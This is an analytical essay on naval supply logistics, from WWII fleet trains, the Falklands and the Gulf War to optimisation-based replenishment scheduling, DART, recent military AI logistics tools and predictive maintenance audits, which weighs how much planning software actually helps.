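By 1944 the US Navy was fighting much closer to Japan, and its permanent ports were too far behind. It created service squadrons, which were groups of supply ships, repair ships, barges and floating docks that could turn an empty lagoon into a base. The most famous of these bases was at Ulithi, an atoll in the Caroline Islands that American troops occupied in September 1944. Ulithi is about 3,600 miles west of Pearl Harbor and 1,200 miles from Okinawa, the site of the war's last major landing. At the speed and loading times used in the earlier worked example, an oiler supplying a fleet off Okinawa would need 15 days for a round trip from Ulithi and 30 from Pearl Harbor. Commercial tankers carried the fuel as far as Ulithi.

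American planners had foreseen this need well before the war. In studies of a possible war with Japan, the Navy concluded that it would have to advance step by step with mobile bases and floating docks. Robert Carney, later the admiral in charge of naval logistics, recalled knowing in the mid-1930s what the fleet needed and how far short it was. Congress had not provided the money. This weakens the case for planning software, because the Navy lacked the ships even though its forecast was right.

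Shipyards closed the gap. The Navy's fleet support ships rose from 124 after Pearl Harbor to 282 by April 1943, and its cargo ships and transports from 72 to 257, according to Luebke and colleagues. Using a wider count, *Rescuing the Unreachable* (Fensterer, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) finds that 3,140 ships, more than half the Navy's total, had a supply role.

Planning also improved as the Navy's statistical section grew from one officer, two civilians and three clerks before the war to more than 230 people. Even so, staff could not estimate how much repair work the fleet would need, so they sent more ships. One squadron began with two repair ships and two destroyer tenders, which repair and supply destroyers. By mid-1945 it had 17 repair ships and nine tenders. Luebke and colleagues conclude that the Navy solved its supply problem by "brute force". Small boats remained in short supply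 until the end of the war because production never caught up with demand.

The American record is therefore weak evidence of what better planning would have done for a navy without such shipyards. The British Pacific Fleet is a closer test. In March 1945 Britain sent four fleet carriers, two battleships, five cruisers and 11 destroyers to attack airfields on the Sakishima Islands, southwest of Okinawa. Their main base was Sydney, roughly 4,000 miles away, and they had a forward anchorage about halfway, at Manus, north of New Guinea. The United States had accepted the fleet on condition that it supply itself.

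Britain put together a fleet train, its name for the supply ships that followed the warships. These were naval auxiliaries and merchant ships, with crews of several nationalities. The fleet train had few tankers, and they were often slow. Many could refuel a warship only by trailing a hose astern, which took longer than the American method of steaming side by side, and the hoses often broke. The carriers usually attacked for two days and then withdrew for two or three to refuel and rearm, while American aircraft helped cover the gap. The carriers kept this up for two months, with an eight-day break at Leyte in the Philippines.

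A better schedule might have saved some hours at each meeting with the tankers, but faster pumps and side-by-side refuelling would have saved more. When the fleet joined the attacks on Japan itself in July, it needed help from American oilers despite the condition that it supply itself. In mid-August, a few days before Japan announced its surrender, most of the fleet had to withdraw for lack of tankers, and Britain could keep only a small part of it off Japan. The shortage limited the fleet's reach but didn't change the war's result, because the American fleet stayed.

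### Tankers that never reached Japan

Japan's loss of its tankers is the strongest case against expecting much from planning. Japan went to war in 1941 largely to secure oil, and within months it had captured the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. The fields produced enough oil, but tankers had to carry it about 3,000 miles to the home islands, past American submarines.

Japan's oil imports fell from about 1.75 million barrels in August 1943 to about 360,000 in July 1944, and almost nothing arrived after March 1945. Japan responded by converting freighters into tankers and building new ones. It added more than 600,000 gross tons of tankers in 1944 but lost more than 700,000.

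The shortage also affected the battle fleet. In 1944 Japan kept many of its large warships near Singapore, close to the fuel but far from the shipyards and training schools at home. Its plan for the decisive carrier battle that summer at first kept the fleet near the western Caroline Islands, because there were too few tankers to support it further out. The navy extended that range by letting ships burn unrefined Borneo crude, which gave off dangerous vapour. It lost the Battle of the Philippine Sea mainly because its pilots had little training and the Americans had more aircraft and radar. The pilots' lack of training was partly due to the fuel shortage.

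If a perfect schedule had let every surviving tanker deliver a tenth more oil, Japan's imports in July 1944 would have risen by 36,000 barrels, less than 3 per cent of the fall in monthly imports since the previous August. Quicker turnarounds would also have sent each tanker through waters patrolled by submarines more often.

Japan did lose ships and cargo through planning mistakes. The army and navy each controlled their own merchant ships and oilfields and shared them reluctantly, so some vessels sailed empty past cargo that belonged to the other service. Japan did not set up a central command for convoy escorts until November 1943. An earlier convoy system would have saved tankers, perhaps many, but it needed escort ships and aircraft that the navy had not built, and officers willing to release some for dull escort work. Orderly scheduling also made convoys easier to find, because they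 radioed their expected noon positions and American codebreakers passed these to submarines. Any navy that plans its supply centrally therefore has to keep those plans secure.

### One ship in the South Atlantic

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982, and the first large group of British ships sailed three days later. The islands are about 7,000 nautical miles from Britain. The force eventually numbered more than 100 ships, with two aircraft carriers at its centre. Roughly half were merchant vessels, which the government chartered or requisitioned because the navy had far too few transports and tankers. Shipyards fitted some of them with helicopter decks and refuelling gear within days.

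Ascension Island, a British territory with an American-built airfield, lies about halfway. It has no real harbour, but ships could anchor offshore while aircraft brought in whatever they had left behind. The ships needed the stop because dockers had loaded stores in the order the lorries arrived, and crews at Ascension spent days moving them between ships by helicopter and landing craft. This was the 1942 problem on a smaller scale, and a good loading plan would have prevented much of it. The delay probably did Britain little harm, since the landing ships had to wait for other forces anyway.

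On 25 May two Exocet anti-ship missiles hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a requisitioned container ship. Twelve men died. The ship was carrying tents for more than 4,000 troops and most of the heavy helicopters meant to move the army across East Falkland. The fire destroyed three Chinooks and six smaller Wessex helicopters, leaving the force with one Chinook, which had been in the air. Many of the infantry crossed the island on foot.

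Whether that was a planning failure is debatable. A planner who wanted the fewest voyages would have put the helicopters on one large ship, which is roughly what happened. A planner concerned about a missile hit would have spread them out, if a second ship with enough deck space had been available. Software could have shown how much of the campaign's transport depended on one ship, but it could not have supplied spare Chinooks or protected the ship, which had almost no defences.

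British troops won the land campaign, and the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June. But the day before, Sandy Woodward, the admiral commanding the carrier group, noted that nearly half of the destroyers and frigates had almost no fighting capability left. Repair facilities were thousands of miles away and winter was setting in. The navy might have had to leave within weeks regardless of its supply schedule.

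### Containers nobody could identify

The Gulf War of 1990–91 is the closest case to a pure failure of logistics information. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States sent more than 500,000 troops to the region. Well over 90 percent of their cargo travelled by sea, about 8,700 miles from the American east coast. The US military shipped some 40,000 containers and had to open more than half of them on arrival to find out what was inside.

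Depots packed goods for several units into one container, and the paperwork often listed only a general description or went missing. Computers at the depots, the ports and the units did not share records. A unit waiting for a part couldn't tell whether it was at sea, on the quay or still in a warehouse in Pennsylvania, so it ordered the part again. The second order took up space on another ship and added to the heap at the port.

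The goods had crossed an ocean and were a few hours' drive from the people who wanted them, so the problem at that point in the chain was not a lack of ships, piers or factories. Accurate labels and a shared database would have solved most of it, and the US military later fitted containers with radio tags for this purpose. An early AI planning program, DART, helped staff schedule the movement of forces in this war, but scheduling a container to the right port does not show what is in it. A machine-learned forecast of demand would also have counted the duplicate orders as real ones.

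The same sealift was also short of usable ships. The Navy had eight fast cargo ships for moving heavy army units, and one, the *Antares*, broke down in the Atlantic with part of a division's equipment aboard. The government kept older cargo ships in reserve, but only about a quarter of the first group it called up were ready on time. It chartered foreign ships to fill the gap, as it had in 1907.

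None of this stopped the coalition. Saudi Arabia provided modern ports and plenty of fuel, Iraq left the supply ships almost untouched, and the coalition had more than five months to build up its forces before the air campaign began. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The container problem wasted money, shipping space and soldiers' time, but only a longer campaign or an attack on the ports could have shown whether it might have caused a defeat.

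### What famous cases can prove

Nouméa and the 1991 containers show that planning failures were real and sometimes large. In both cases, supplies travelled most of the way and then stopped, partly because of bad organisation. But eight examples cannot establish how often planning matters, or how much it matters on average, especially since historians remember these operations because something went badly wrong or very nearly did.

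Successful supply leaves few records beyond a line in a log when a tanker arrives on time, and Wetselaar writes of logisticians who prefer to enjoy "the resounding silence that comes with a job well-done". The comparison therefore omits thousands of routine deliveries, many of which may have succeeded because of good planning. It also omits the operations that admirals never attempted because their staff told them the fuel would run out. If those were common, supply limited naval reach far more often than a list of battles suggests.

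Supply is also hard to judge by who won. Politics limited the Russian fleet's choice of ports and set the terms on which the British could join the Americans in 1945. At Guadalcanal, naval losses and the fear of more drove away the supply ships. A historian who looks only at the result may credit the planners with a victory that pilots won, or blame them for a defeat in which they did their job. More direct measures, such as tons unloaded per day or days a ship spent waiting, are more useful, which is why Nouméa counts for more in this comparison than Tsushima.

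Better forecasts can also lead a navy to reject a risky operation that would have succeeded. The American commanders nearest to Guadalcanal asked for a delay because they lacked ships and supplies, and Washington refused. Dyer doubts that the Navy would have landed when it did if it had fully understood the supply problem, and thinks the landing was just early enough to succeed. Forecasts from a planning program with good data would probably have supported the commanders' request for a delay.

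The old cases may lead us to overestimate what software can add today. Turner's staff worked with pencil lists, airmail and unreliable radio, and would have been far better off with even an ordinary database. A modern navy has already made at least part of that improvement, so AI can add only what labels, radios and spreadsheets don't already provide.

A fairer test would examine every deployment by one navy over ten years, including the uneventful ones, and record each day a ship left its station early or could not sail. For each of those days, an analyst would note what the ship lacked and whether another ship, port or depot within reach could have spared it. The share of days when one could have would be an upper limit on the share of lost days that better planning could recover.

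## How planning software assigns ships, cargo and routes

A fleet's supply schedule lists which supply ship meets which warship, on what day and with what cargo. In the US Navy, a scheduler in each regional fleet issues a daily forecast of these meetings for the next several weeks, according to *Scheduling combat logistic force replenishments at sea for the US Navy* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2019). *Statistical Sensitivity Analysis of the Replenishment at Sea Planner* (Deiter, 2022) describes how schedulers once did this with hand-drawn maps, fuel charts and tracking boards. They now have the Replenishment at Sea Planner, an optimisation program from the Naval Postgraduate School.

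### From stock reports to a schedule

The scheduler first has to find out where every ship is and what supplies it has left. American warships and supply ships send a daily report of their position, fuel, stores and ammunition. Software can gather these figures and flag reports that are missing or look odd. Someone still has to decide whether to believe an odd figure or ask the crew to check it.

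The next step is to forecast what each ship will have used by the time a supply ship can reach it. The simplest method multiplies the Navy's planning factors by the number of days. It uses different rates for transit, patrol and combat because a single average would miss the surges that Morse warned about. Machine learning can improve these rates by finding how a ship's past fuel use varied with speed, weather and flying. It cannot predict what orders the ship will get next week, so the forecast still depends on the operations staff.

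The software then generates a schedule within limits that people have set. They decide how low a warship's tanks may fall, which ports are open and whether a supply ship may leave its own region.

A good planner compares several schedules. Deiter ran the Navy's program repeatedly on 60-day scenarios in the western Pacific, changing one condition after another. Each extra day between deliveries saved about 68,000 gallons of the supply ships' own fuel, worth about $187,000, but left the warships with less fuel before each delivery. The program can calculate both effects, but a commander has to judge whether the savings justify the smaller reserve.

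When an oiler breaks down or a government closes a port, the scheduler has to decide whether to patch the old plan or run the program again. A simple case takes ten seconds to solve, but Deiter reports that most take two hours or more. Even a small change in the inputs can produce a completely different schedule, which is a problem when many ships have already sailed. The scheduler can limit the disruption by keeping the next few days' meetings fixed and letting the program change only the later ones.

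Deiter tested a statistical model that predicts the effect of a change without running the full program. With two carrier groups, it correctly predicted in 82 per cent of cases whether the groups would fall below 30 per cent of their supplies. That is accurate enough to help a scheduler decide whether to rerun the program, but too unreliable to replace the program.

### Turning the sea into a network

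To put the problem in a form an optimiser can search, planners usually start with a network whose points are ports, canals and meeting places and whose links are sea routes, each with a sailing time. They copy the whole network for every time step, which may be a day or a four-hour watch, so Singapore on Monday and Singapore on Tuesday become separate points. A three-day voyage links Singapore on Monday to the fleet on Thursday, and a day's wait in port links Singapore on Monday to Singapore on Tuesday. A ship's schedule is one unbroken path through these copies, so no ship can be in two places at once.

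Each possible movement has a variable that equals 1 if the ship makes it and 0 if it does not. Other variables record how much cargo moves, and these can take any value up to a limit. For fuel, the main rules look like this:

fuel on board tomorrow = fuel on board today − fuel burned + fuel delivered

fuel delivered ≤ supply ship's capacity × visit (1 or 0)

shortfall ≥ safety level − fuel on board

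The second rule ensures that no fuel arrives unless a supply ship does. The third measures how far a warship has fallen below its safety level, and the shortfall is zero if it has not. The optimiser then looks for the schedule that gives the lowest value of the objective:

(penalty × total shortfall) + cost of sailing

People choose the penalty. If it is low, the program will leave some warships half-empty to save fuel, but if it is high, the program will send oilers almost anywhere to prevent a shortage. According to Brown and colleagues, the Navy's planner can switch between minimising the cost of delivery in peacetime and maximising deliveries in conflict.

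The model that led to the Navy's planner, described in *Optimizing the US Navy's Combat Logistics Force* (Brown and Carlyle, 2008), uses a more compact version of this method. It starts with 102 points around the world, including 32 ports, and adds the planned tracks of the warship groups, which brings a typical case to about 900 points and 64,000 links. A standard algorithm finds the shortest sailing time between every pair of points. The model then needs only one yes-or-no variable for each combination of supply ship, group and day, plus a rule that leaves enough days between visits for the ship to reload in port. With about 25 supply ships, 13 groups and 181 days, that still makes 58,825 variables.

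No computer could test every combination, so the solver rules most of them out. It first lets the yes-or-no variables take fractions, as if a ship could make 0.4 of a visit. This easier problem is quick to solve, and no real schedule can cost less than its solution. The solver then picks one visit and solves the problem twice, once with the visit fixed at 0 and once at 1. It keeps splitting the problem and drops any branch whose lowest possible cost is above that of the best real schedule found so far. If the scheduler stops it early, it can still calculate the most that its best schedule could cost above the optimum.

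Brown and Carlyle penalize fuel shortfalls at three levels. In their example values, the penalty per barrel is ten times as high below the lower emergency level as below the ordinary safety level, and a thousand times as high below zero. Negative fuel stocks are physically impossible, but the model allows them so that it always returns a schedule, even when the supply ships cannot meet the demand. A planner who checks the list of visits but not the stock levels beside it could miss that the plan is impossible.

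### Two supply ships and three warships

A small example shows how an optimal schedule can beat a sensible rule of thumb. Five ships lie along one sea route, with supply ship A at the western end. Warship 1 is one day's sailing east of A, warship 2 is three days east, supply ship B is four and warship 3 is seven. Each supply ship carries enough fuel for two warships. The warships stay where they are, and fuel transfers take negligible time. The aim is to reach every warship before it falls to half its fuel.

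| Warship | Falls to half its fuel | Arrival under "nearest first" | Arrival under the best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 5 | Day 1, from A | Day 1, from A |
| 2 | Day 3 | Day 1, from B | Day 3, from A |
| 3 | Day 4 | Day 5, from B | Day 3, from B |

Under "serve the nearest first", B goes to warship 2 because it is only a day away. B then has to sail four days back east and reaches warship 3 a day late. "Serve the emptiest first" does no better, because warship 2 is also the emptiest and B is the closest ship to it.

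There are 12 possible plans if neither supply ship can serve all three warships. Two of them keep every warship at or above half, and the one that uses less fuel is in the table's last column. In that plan, supply ship B skips the nearest warship and goes straight to warship 3, while A serves warship 1 and then warship 2. The supply ships sail six ship-days in total, the same as under "nearest first", so the plan removes the shortage without using more fuel.

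A person could find this answer by hand in a few minutes. Deiter considers scheduling easy for up to about five customer ships in a single group, but too hard for people to do well when several groups are moving. The example also depends on one supply ship visiting two customers in a trip. Brown and Carlyle found that allowing such trips made the model much slower and didn't help in their large scenarios, where each customer was a whole group of warships. In a 30-day test with three groups in the Persian Gulf and a single supply ship, allowing them modestly raised the lowest stock levels.

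### When the stock record is wrong

Suppose A gave some fuel to an allied frigate yesterday and nobody updated the record. The database still shows enough for two warships, but A has enough for only one. The optimiser produces the same schedule as before, with no warning. A fills warship 1 and arrives at warship 2 on day 3 with nothing to deliver. B is at warship 3 by then and needs four days to come back, so warship 2 spends four days below its safety level.

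With the correct figure, the optimiser would have chosen the "nearest first" plan, in which warship 3 is short for one day. The wrong record makes the optimiser's schedule worse than this rule of thumb, because the schedule relies on all the fuel that A seemed to have, while the rule of thumb happened to use less of it.

In this case A's captain would probably notice the mistake on reading the schedule. An error in a warehouse count is harder to catch, because it may not be discovered until someone opens an empty crate at sea. Software can reject a negative stock or a ship that appears to have crossed an ocean overnight, but it can't detect a believable number that is wrong, so someone has to count the stock from time to time. Planners can also keep a reserve in case the records are wrong, though this gives up some of the efficiency that the optimiser found.

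### DART and the claim that it paid for AI research

The best-known success in this field is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART, from the Gulf War of 1990–91. It began as a research project at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Developers built a working version in the autumn of 1990, when US Transportation Command, which organises the movement of American forces, needed to revise its plans faster. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) reports that the command and US European Command used it that winter.

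A deployment plan was a large database of the units and cargo to be moved. On the older systems, creating or changing a plan often took longer than the crisis it was meant for. DART put the database on a desktop workstation with maps and graphs. A planner could edit the plan and run a simulation to check whether the available ships and aircraft could carry it out. This differed from the optimisation described above because the planner proposed the changes and the software only tested them. A later system in the same research programme generated plans itself, according to BBN's *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997).

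Berliner and colleagues, who developed DART, write that the functions it supported were "not new capabilities", but that it cut the time between running a simulation and changing the plan from days, in many cases, to minutes. That is believable, since the old systems were slow and awkward. But it is the developers' own estimate, and it describes how fast planners worked, not how soon tanks reached Saudi Arabia. The developers also expected that easier access to the data might create a need to make the data more accurate. Unidentified containers were piling up in Saudi ports at the time, which suggests they were right.

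The well-known claim about DART's savings comes from the US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994). It states that DART "reportedly more than offset" everything DARPA had spent on AI research in 30 years, but the passage gives no figure for the savings and doesn't explain where they came from. *Smart Planning* (Tate, 1996) dropped the word "reportedly" and cited the assessment for a bigger claim, that DART had paid back all US government investment in AI over 30 years.

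The assessment puts the Defense Department's spending on AI research at about $125 million a year between 1989 and 1994. To repay even a few years of that spending, DART would have had to save several hundred million dollars in one winter, presumably by avoiding flights and voyages. That is conceivable in a deployment as large as the Gulf War's, but without a list of the avoided trips, the claim is only an anecdote.

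### What the Replenishment at Sea Planner saved

The Navy's own planner has a longer record and is in routine use. Fifth Fleet, the US fleet in the Middle East, began using it in Bahrain on 5 February 2013, and its developers hoped it would save millions of dollars in fuel (Stewart, *NPS Developed Replenishment at Sea Program Could Save Millions*, 2013). A scheduler enters the warships' movements, supplies and ports in an Excel workbook and gets back a set of routes. By 2014 the staff in Singapore was also using it, according to a contract notice (Naval Postgraduate School, *Research for the Replenishment at Sea Planner (RASP)*, 2014).

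Four years after the launch, Brown, DeGrange and colleagues (2017) reported in *Scheduling combat logistics force replenishments at sea for the US Navy* that the planner "is saving the U.S. Navy millions of dollars a year". They built the planner, so an outside check is valuable.

*A Baseline Analysis of Combat Logistics Force Scheduling Efficiency* (Cribbs, 2016) compared Fifth Fleet's voyages in 2009 and 2010 with those in 2013 and 2015. It measured how much of each voyage a supply ship spent on the way to a customer rather than returning to port, and how much of its capacity the ship delivered.

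| Fifth Fleet supply ships | 2009 and 2010 | 2013 and 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distance sailed on the way to customers | 66% | 65% |
| Share of capacity delivered per voyage | 18% | 20% |
| Cost per cubic metre delivered | $101 | $137 |

Cribbs found a "minimal increase in efficiency at best". The small rise in the second row came largely from one fast supply ship, the *Rainier*, which had two exceptionally full quarters in 2013 while supporting a carrier group. The cost per cubic metre went up, but it varied so much from quarter to quarter that the increase may mean little. The Navy's operations also changed between the two periods, and four years of data are not enough to separate the effect of those changes from that of the software.

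The thesis may also understate the planner's savings, because Cribbs assumed that every supply ship sailed at 14 knots and burned the same amount of fuel each day, both before and after the planner was introduced. The developers expected some of the savings to come from slower sailing, since scheduling mistakes force supply ships to hurry and fuel use climbs steeply with speed. Cribbs's figures would miss those savings, so the developers' claim and the thesis could both be right.

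The largest published savings figure comes from *Rolling Horizon Implementation of the Replenishment at Sea Planner* (Wright, 2023). Wright notes that schedulers use a quick approximate method because the exact model takes too long. Wright's alternative solves the schedule a few weeks at a time and carries part of each solution into the next. In four scenarios, it saved $15–22 million over 60 days compared with the exact model after two hours of computing. If the saving were all fuel, it would equal what eight to eleven supply ships burn when they sail every day, at the consumption and price that Cribbs used. Most likely the exact model had found only poor schedules in two hours. The result is good evidence for the new method, but it is the hardest of the published figures to use because it doesn't measure how much the Navy would save compared with its current schedules.

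Saving a few million dollars is worthwhile, but it funds little time at sea. By Cribbs's figures, a supply ship burns about $33,000 of fuel a day, so $5 million a year pays for roughly 150 days of sailing, less than half a year for one ship.

According to the thesis, Fifth Fleet's supply ships delivered about a fifth of their capacity in peacetime, both before and after the planning software was introduced. Like the *Kanawha* in 2026, they could have delivered much more in a surge without any new software. Planning would matter more once the ships were sailing full, but the Navy has published no comparable before-and-after figures for that situation.

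### The tools of 2025 and 2026

The newest tools mostly address a different question, how much of each item to keep in each place. Manifest, a program from the American company Tagup, forecasts demand from past transactions and simulates different stock levels to see how cost and readiness change. A Marine medical logistics company uses it routinely for supplies in California, northern Australia and the Philippines. *Collaborating With Universities and Small Business Innovation Research* (Mata, Zhao and Polera, 2025) reports that Manifest cut operating costs by more than 20 per cent while maintaining readiness. Choosing which equipment to send on a deployment took seconds instead of hours or days.

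Tagup's more recent figures are 25 per cent lower purchasing costs and 30 per cent less materiel handled, according to Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026). All these numbers come from people with a stake in them. Polera works for Tagup, and Mata is an officer in the Marine logistics group that uses the program. An independent test would run the software at some supply points and not at others, and compare how often each group lacked something a patient needed.

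Medical supplies are also a favourable case for this kind of software. Many expire, so ordering less saves money directly, and they weigh little. By contrast, a carrier strike group uses about 730 short tons of fuel a day at the peacetime rates in Doyle's thesis, against 59 tons of food, parts and other stores combined. Even if better forecasts cut every kind of stores by 30 per cent, the group's daily supplies would weigh only 2 per cent less. A distant fleet would benefit most from having the right part on board. Mata and colleagues estimate that Manifest could have raised readiness by up to 13 per cent, but this remains a projection because the unit faced a budget cut and took the savings first.

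Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, is testing Manifest for a whole theatre, under a change to a $2.1 million contract. To check whether a unit has what it needs, planners must now search several databases and build a spreadsheet, which can take days. The command wants to see if the software can combine the data and compare possible plans in hours, or almost at once. It has not reported a result.

The Army's work in the Pacific is further along in that the 8th Theater Sustainment Command already uses AI to study demand and decide what to store near the front. Its commander, Major General Gavin Gardner, described this use to reporters in May 2026 but gave no measurements of its results, according to Defense One's *Army using AI, robot boats for Pacific logistics* (2026). Rune Technologies, another American company, has developed TyrOS for military units that now track supplies on spreadsheets and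 whiteboards. TyrOS forecasts what units will need, and the company says it keeps working when they lose their network connection. Army units have tried it, but the evidence here is the company's own description, not measured results.

The Navy's supply command was at an earlier stage in February 2026, when its leaders spent a day with the Naval Postgraduate School learning about AI and drawing up possible projects, as Yanik (2026) reports in *NAVSUP leaders, Naval Postgraduate School develop strategies to incorporate AI*. These were ideas for tools, so a fleet can't plan with them yet.

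### What the newer AI adds

Much of what these products promise is old. DART let planners test "what if?" scenarios in 1990. In 1996 DARPA started an $80 million project to track supplies, plan deliveries and replan when conditions changed, according to *The DARPA advanced logistics project*. Brown and Carlyle's model optimised supply schedules in 2008. Today's products may track, plan and replan better than earlier systems did.

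The clearest advance is in preparing the data. One database may list a "pump, fuel" and another a "fuel pump assy", and a language model can flag them as likely the same item far faster than a clerk can. That would help with work that takes Marine planners days. The model can also wrongly merge different parts with similar names, so someone who knows the equipment should check the important matches.

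Machine-learned forecasts are a second advance, at least for items with a long history of use. In the medical unit, Manifest could learn from two years of transactions. A navy has no comparable record for predicting how many missiles it would fire in a future war, so the old planning tables may work at least as well for that.

Being able to ask questions in plain language mainly changes who can use the software. Manifest's conversational interface, Argus, lets a Marine explore a scenario without knowing how to write a database query. An optimiser still has to produce the schedule, because a language model that answers from general knowledge can write a fluent but impossible schedule, such as one in which an oiler sails at 40 knots.

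AI can also write the planning tools. The Naval Postgraduate School developed its planner in 2010, and Fifth Fleet started using it three years later. With a coding model, a staff officer might now build a small scheduling program for one region's ports and rules in days. Testing it would take longer than writing it, because a missing constraint, such as harbour depth, may go unnoticed until the program sends a deep-draught oiler to a shallow harbour. A navy with a few good analysts could get a useful planner without a large software budget.

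## What failure prediction does for readiness

A supply schedule can only use ships that are fit to sail, and one broken pump can take an oiler out of it for weeks. The aim of predictive maintenance is to replace the pump before it breaks. Navies otherwise rely on two older methods, repairing parts after they break (reactive maintenance) and replacing them at fixed intervals, whatever their condition (preventive maintenance). GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit of predictive maintenance in the US armed services, gives the example of a tyre that mechanics change every 30,000 miles or three years. Some tyres will still have plenty of use left when they are changed, and others will burst before they are due.

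### From a sensor reading to a repair

Sensors record a machine's vibration, temperature or pressure, and repair records show when similar parts failed in the past. A model uses both to estimate how much life a part has left. This doesn't always require AI. Suppose a pump's vibration reads 4 on some scale, engineers treat 7 as the limit, and the reading rises by 0.01 for every hour the pump runs:

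remaining life = (limit − current reading) ÷ rise per hour = (7 − 4) ÷ 0.01 = 300 hours

At 20 hours a day, the pump will reach its limit in 15 days. Wear seldom increases at a constant rate, so a machine-learned model estimates the usual wear curve from past failures and adjusts it for speed and load.

When the estimate falls below a set level, the software sends an alert. A sailor inspects the pump, the supply system delivers a part, and someone has to find a time and place to fit it. The forecast prevents the breakdown only if

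remaining life > time to inspect + time to get the part + wait for a repair slot

If the part takes 30 days to arrive, 15 days' notice is too short, but it still helps because the crew can order the part early and run the pump less.

GAO found problems at nearly every step of this chain. The Navy had increased some sensor readings from one an hour to one a second, but its ships had limited bandwidth for sending the data ashore. On the destroyer *Mason*, the first Navy ship to test the method, the crew ignored the alerts at first, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. Sailors acted on more alerts after the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew. Air Force maintainers of the KC-135 tanker lacked the extra spare parts needed to act on a forecast.

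Prediction can temporarily worsen a parts shortage. Military depots overhaul many used parts and reissue them, but a unit that orders a replacement early can't send in the old part yet because it is still using it.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good model raises many false alarms, because most components are healthy at any given time. Suppose a ship has 1,000 components, 20 of which will fail in the next month, and a model catches 80 per cent of these failures but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the healthy components. It would raise 16 true alarms and 49 false ones, and miss four failures. A sailor who checks all 65 alarms would find a real fault about one time in four.

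| Change to the example | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Model catches 95% of failures | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Model wrongly flags 1% of healthy parts | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 100 components will fail, not 20 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 2 components will fail, not 20 | 1.6 | 50 | 3% |

Wrongly flagging fewer healthy parts greatly raises the share of alarms that are true, while catching more failures hardly changes it. The last row shows that nearly every alarm on very reliable equipment will be false.

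GAO mentions an airline that claims more than 95 per cent of its alerts are valid. In the example, that would mean less than one false alarm among 980 healthy components. The airline may send an alert only when the evidence is overwhelming, or it may count an alert as valid whenever a mechanic finds some wear.

A model can be worth using even if only one in four of its alerts is correct. The crew makes about four inspections for every real fault it finds, which is worth the time if an inspection takes an hour and the failure would stop the engines. But a tired crew may replace every part the software flags without inspecting it. The crew would then use 65 spares to prevent 16 failures, and a ship on deployment might wait weeks for more spares.

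Maintenance crews also have trouble learning afterwards which alarms were true. If a technician removes a bearing because of a forecast, nobody can see whether it would have failed, so somebody has to examine it for damage. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense's Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022) found no standard way to mark parts that technicians had removed on a forecast. Without such a mark, the repair records may count healthy parts as failures, and engineers will train the next model on them.

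### How much availability can rise

Operational availability has a simple formula:

operational availability = up time ÷ (up time + down time)

A ship that is usable for 150 days and then out of service for 50 has an availability of 75 per cent. Suppose it spends 20 of those 50 days on unplanned repairs and the other 30 on planned work and waiting at a shipyard. If prediction halves the time spent on unplanned repairs, the ship is out of service for 40 days after every 150 days of use, and availability rises to 150 ÷ 190, or about 79 per cent. A navy calculates how many ships it must own by dividing the number it needs at sea by availability, so it could own 5 per cent fewer.

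Ending unplanned repairs would raise availability only to 83 per cent, because the 30 days at the shipyard would remain. If the yard then fell ten days behind, availability would drop back to 79 per cent. Even halving the unplanned days is optimistic, since someone still has to replace the part. Prediction saves time mainly because the part and the technician can be ready in advance, and because a worn bearing can be replaced before it wrecks the whole pump.

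The Marine Corps has reported a result of about this size. After 18 months of predictive maintenance on its amphibious assault vehicles, down time fell by 32 per cent and maintenance hours by 69 per cent, according to GAO, but availability rose by only 6 per cent. The down time and availability figures are consistent if the vehicles were already available roughly 80 per cent of the time, because even a large cut in the remaining down time would then add little availability.

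### What the auditors found

The Defense Department first told its services to adopt predictive maintenance in 2002. Two decades later, its inspector general planned to measure whether the method had met its goals for cost and availability. The auditors found that the services had not fully adopted it for any weapon system, so they studied how far adoption had progressed instead. They defined full adoption as maintainers regularly replacing parts based on forecasts, outside a test or pilot project.

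GAO reported six months later that the services had equipment and pilot projects but few ways to judge them. The Army had fitted all its Apache and Black Hawk helicopters with the technology but did not regularly use it on any aircraft to decide when to replace parts or put off preventive work. The Navy was running pilot projects on three destroyers. No service had a single office with the authority, staff and money to lead the effort.

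The services tied the number of maintainers to the hours of work, which gave units a reason to avoid failure prediction. The Cipher Brief's *Is AI the right fit for predictive military maintenance?* describes an Army truck unit in Hawaii that saved 6,100 hours in a year and that the Army had to exempt from staff cuts so that it could spend the time on other repairs.

The Navy was ahead of the other services in that it had chosen something to measure. On destroyers, it aimed to cut reactive work from 55 per cent of maintenance in 2021 to 38 per cent in 2025 and raise predictive work from nothing to 24 per cent. For the F/A-18, its main carrier fighter, it aimed to cut the reactive share from 40 to 20 per cent. These targets describe the mix of work, not its effect on availability. If inspections after false alarms count as predictive maintenance, a crew could move towards the target without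 its ship spending any more time at sea.

By January 2026 the services had carried out nine of GAO's 16 recommendations, including all four for the Navy. The Navy now has plans and a dashboard, and requires its commands to report results every year. These steps make it possible to check whether availability has risen, but don't show that it has. The Army, Air Force and Marine Corps still had to set measures and monitor results, and the Marine Corps also lacked an overall plan.

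### The strongest result so far

The most impressive success has been in reducing cases of pilots affected by low oxygen or a loss of cabin pressure. In F/A-18s and the closely related EA-18G, these cases rose from 13 in 2010 to 165 in 2017. In 2019 the Navy introduced the Hornet Health Assessment and Readiness Tool to find failing components before they endanger the crew. The Navy told GAO that cases then fell by about 80 per cent, which would mean about 33 a year if measured from the 2017 level. The Navy also estimated that it had avoided $110 million in costs across some 400 aircraft.

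This is strong evidence that failure prediction can work in a navy, because a drop that large is unlikely to be chance. But the figures are the Navy's own, there was no comparison group, and other changes to the aircraft or their maintenance may have contributed.

The Navy and Marine Corps had a similar success with H-1 helicopters. Maintainers found and replaced cracked or contaminated bearings. The services estimate that this prevented 29 emergency landings, though nobody can know how many of the bearings would have failed in flight.

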